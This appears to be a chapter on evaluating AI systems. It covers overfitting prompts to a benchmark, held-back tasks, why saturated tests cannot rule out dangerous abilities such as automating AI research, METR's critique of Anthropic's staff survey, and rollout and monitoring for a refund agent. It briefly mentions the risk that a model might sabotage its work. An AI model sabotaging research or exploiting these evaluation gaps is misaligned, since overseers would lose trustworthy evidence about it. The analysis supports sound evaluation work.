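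A team may treat two models as interchangeable because their scores are equal. In *Beyond the resolve rate*, Plantenberg and Damonte (2026) describe a private benchmark at the software company JetBrains on which Claude Opus 4.7 and a model from another developer solved the same number of tasks. They warn that a team that looked only at this result might choose the cheaper model. For the shop, missing an improvement usually does less harm than missing a fault, because the old version still works.

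### Tuning to a suite the team knows

After a few months with the same thirty tasks, a team starts to fit its system to them. When someone rewrites the prompt, runs the suite and keeps the higher-scoring version, some of the gain may be luck. Suppose the team tries 20 equally good prompts, each with a true pass rate of 80%. On average, the best of the 20 will pass 27.7 of the thirty tasks, or 92%. In repeated runs, that prompt will average 24 passes, like the others.

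Fitting can also produce gains that appear again on a rerun but don't carry over to other tasks. If the model fails the gift-card task, somebody might add the sentence "Refund the gift card before the credit card" to the prompt. The model will then pass the task every time, but it may still get the refund wrong when a customer has paid with a store voucher. The training experiments with IFEval and IFBench described earlier showed the same problem on a larger scale.

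A prompt that looks general may have been chosen for one benchmark. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and 81.4% when the prompt told it to use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times. Anthropic reported the higher score separately and kept the lower one in its main table. Following the same instruction for every small bug in the shop's code could be slow and expensive.

A team can detect this kind of fitting with held-back tasks, which nobody looks at while working on the prompt. The shop could write ten extra tasks, run them only before a release and compare the results with those from the original thirty. Running the ten once would cost about $12, so both sets would just fit the $50 budget.

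Ten held-back tasks can reveal only severe overfitting. If the system passes 29 of the 30 familiar tasks and eight of the ten new ones, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 15% of the time. If it passes only seven of the new tasks, the probability is about 4%. A gap could also appear because the new tasks are harder, so the team should run an earlier version of the system on both sets for comparison.

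Held-back tasks also become less useful over time. Once somebody reads a failure and changes the prompt to fix it, that task belongs with the familiar ones. Tasks also stop revealing failures when models become strong enough to solve them. Willison once had a private set of tasks just beyond the abilities of the leading models, but new models solved them one by one and he did not replace them fast enough.

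Held-back tasks do not correct a blind spot that the whole suite shares. If the same people write all forty tasks and none of them thinks to test for an idle session or a flattering reply, the ten held-back tasks will miss those problems too. If the tasks come from public code, the model may already have learned the answers in training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

### When models pass the tests for dangerous abilities

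Developers also use hard tests to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a dangerous task requires the ability that a test measures, failing the test is strong evidence that the model can't do the task. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because the task usually requires other abilities as well.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability. A model with the ability passes the test 95% of the time, and one without it passes 20% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 0.7%. If it passes, the chance rises to 35%. Now suppose models improve until those without the ability pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises the chance only to 10.5%. The test can no longer support a developer's claim that the model is safe or a critic's claim that it is dangerous.

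A failure is evidence of inability only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. In one test, Opus 4.6 made a small, heavily used program at most 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard harness and 427 times faster with an experimental one. A refusal can also look like inability, so for some chemical and biological weapons tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards.

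Faulty checks become more dangerous here. In an ordinary release test, a check that rejects good work makes the model look worse than it is, but in a safety test it makes the model look safer. One of Anthropic's tests used 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 of them on average, just under the threshold of 22.5. OpenAI later found serious faults in most of the hard tasks that it audited in that benchmark, so some of those failures may have been the checks' fault. (Little depended on this result, because Anthropic had already adopted the precautions attached to that threshold.)

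#### The Opus 4.6 system card

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic worries that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that its methods of managing risk would stop working. The model passed most of the automated tests Anthropic had for ruling this ability out.

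| Test | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a small, heavily used program | 100-fold | 190-fold at best in the standard harness |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| Building software that helps a weaker model play a text-based game or similar task | 0.9 | 0.975 at best |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 at best, in two variants |
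| Forecasting, hard variant (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 at best |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% |

Anthropic concluded that the tests were saturated or nearly so, and no longer useful for ruling out the ability, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked whether, with three months of improvements to the surrounding software, the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the last five. It reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and gave the final count as 0 of 16. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had also saturated.

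METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", which covers both a negligible chance and a nearly even one. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether to rule the ability out. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and one of the five never directly gave the answer that the company had counted. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but it relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

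Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and on the safeguards against this. A developer that can't show that a model lacks an ability has to show instead that the ability would not lead to disaster, which requires evidence about the model's behaviour and the developer's precautions.

By September, Anthropic had stopped running most of the automated research tests. For Mythos 5.1, it relied on its staff's experience of using the model, the trend in overall capability, measures of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing, and a new test called CoBench. In CoBench, a model gets a copy of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored lower, so for now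 Anthropic can again cite a low score as evidence that its model can't replace them. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

Close cases still depend on judgement. One of Anthropic's criteria is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. He disputes Anthropic's decision that its November model had not crossed the threshold. Outsiders have little evidence for judging the dispute, because Anthropic had most of what METR found most informative removed from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

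Transcripts of passed tests might recover some of the information lost in a pass/fail score, but the pairwise method in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* badly underestimated the first reasoning models. For a safety claim, underestimating a model's capabilities is more dangerous than overestimating them.

### Other measures, and how long they take

Anthropic's guide to testing agents recommends combining automated tests with several other methods. The table applies these methods to the gaps described above and gives rough costs for the shop.

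| Gap | Measure | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small decline across many tasks | A broader suite | About $123 per version for 100 tasks, plus the time to write them | A day or so before release |
| A fault that needs unusual conditions | Gradual rollout and production monitoring | Software to divide the traffic and record results | Hours for a severe fault, weeks for a slight one |
| A change in manner that no task covers | Reading transcripts | About an hour for 20 | None for customers, if done before release |
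| A loss that matters more to customers than to the team | User reports and A/B tests | Little money, but customers meet the problem first | Days to weeks |
| A gain on longer work | Longer tasks | Several days of writing, and more per run | Days before release |

A gradual rollout limits the damage from severe faults. If the shop handles 100 returns a day and sends 10% of them to the new version, a fault that ruins eight returns in ten will be obvious by the evening, after about eight mistakes rather than the 80 or so that a full release would produce.

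A partial rollout is much less effective against a slight decline. If the rate of wrong refunds rises from 2% to 5%, the shop would need about six weeks for an 80% chance of detecting the change with a tenth of returns on the new version, or about 12 days with half. The new version would cause about 13 extra mistakes in the first case and 18 in the second, so the smaller rollout mostly spreads the harm over a longer period. The calculation also assumes that clerks check every refund from both versions, which would take five hours a day at three minutes per refund.

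Production monitoring is cheaper, but it usually can't detect whether a refund was correct. It can count errors, refunds per conversation, and customers who ask for a human. The shop should also count the model's actions, such as tool calls, because nearly every request to the faulty Kimi deployment finished normally while most of the expected tool calls were missing.

Customer complaints come with real examples and can reveal problems that nobody on the team imagined, but they are one-sided. A customer will probably write to the shop about a refund that is $20 too small, but not about one that is $20 too large. Users also rarely explain why something failed, according to Anthropic, which took weeks to trace the Claude Code complaints to their causes.

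Reading transcripts can catch such problems earlier, and Anthropic suggests reading a sample every week. If a fault affects 5% of conversations, a random sample of 20 will contain at least one example 64% of the time. The reader then has to recognize it, which is hard if the only sign is that the model agrees a little too readily.

Several measures together catch more faults than any one of them, but fewer than they would if their misses were independent. Five independent measures that each missed 30% of faults would together miss only about 0.2%. The idle-session bug got past more than five measures because they shared the same gaps. The shop will gain more from a measure that tests something new, such as sessions that last all day, than from another thirty short tasks.

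The shop also needs a quick way to undo a release. OpenAI could change GPT-4o's prompt within hours of deciding to act, but restoring the old version for everyone took about 24 hours. The shop should keep its old version running during the rollout and practise switching back before it needs to.
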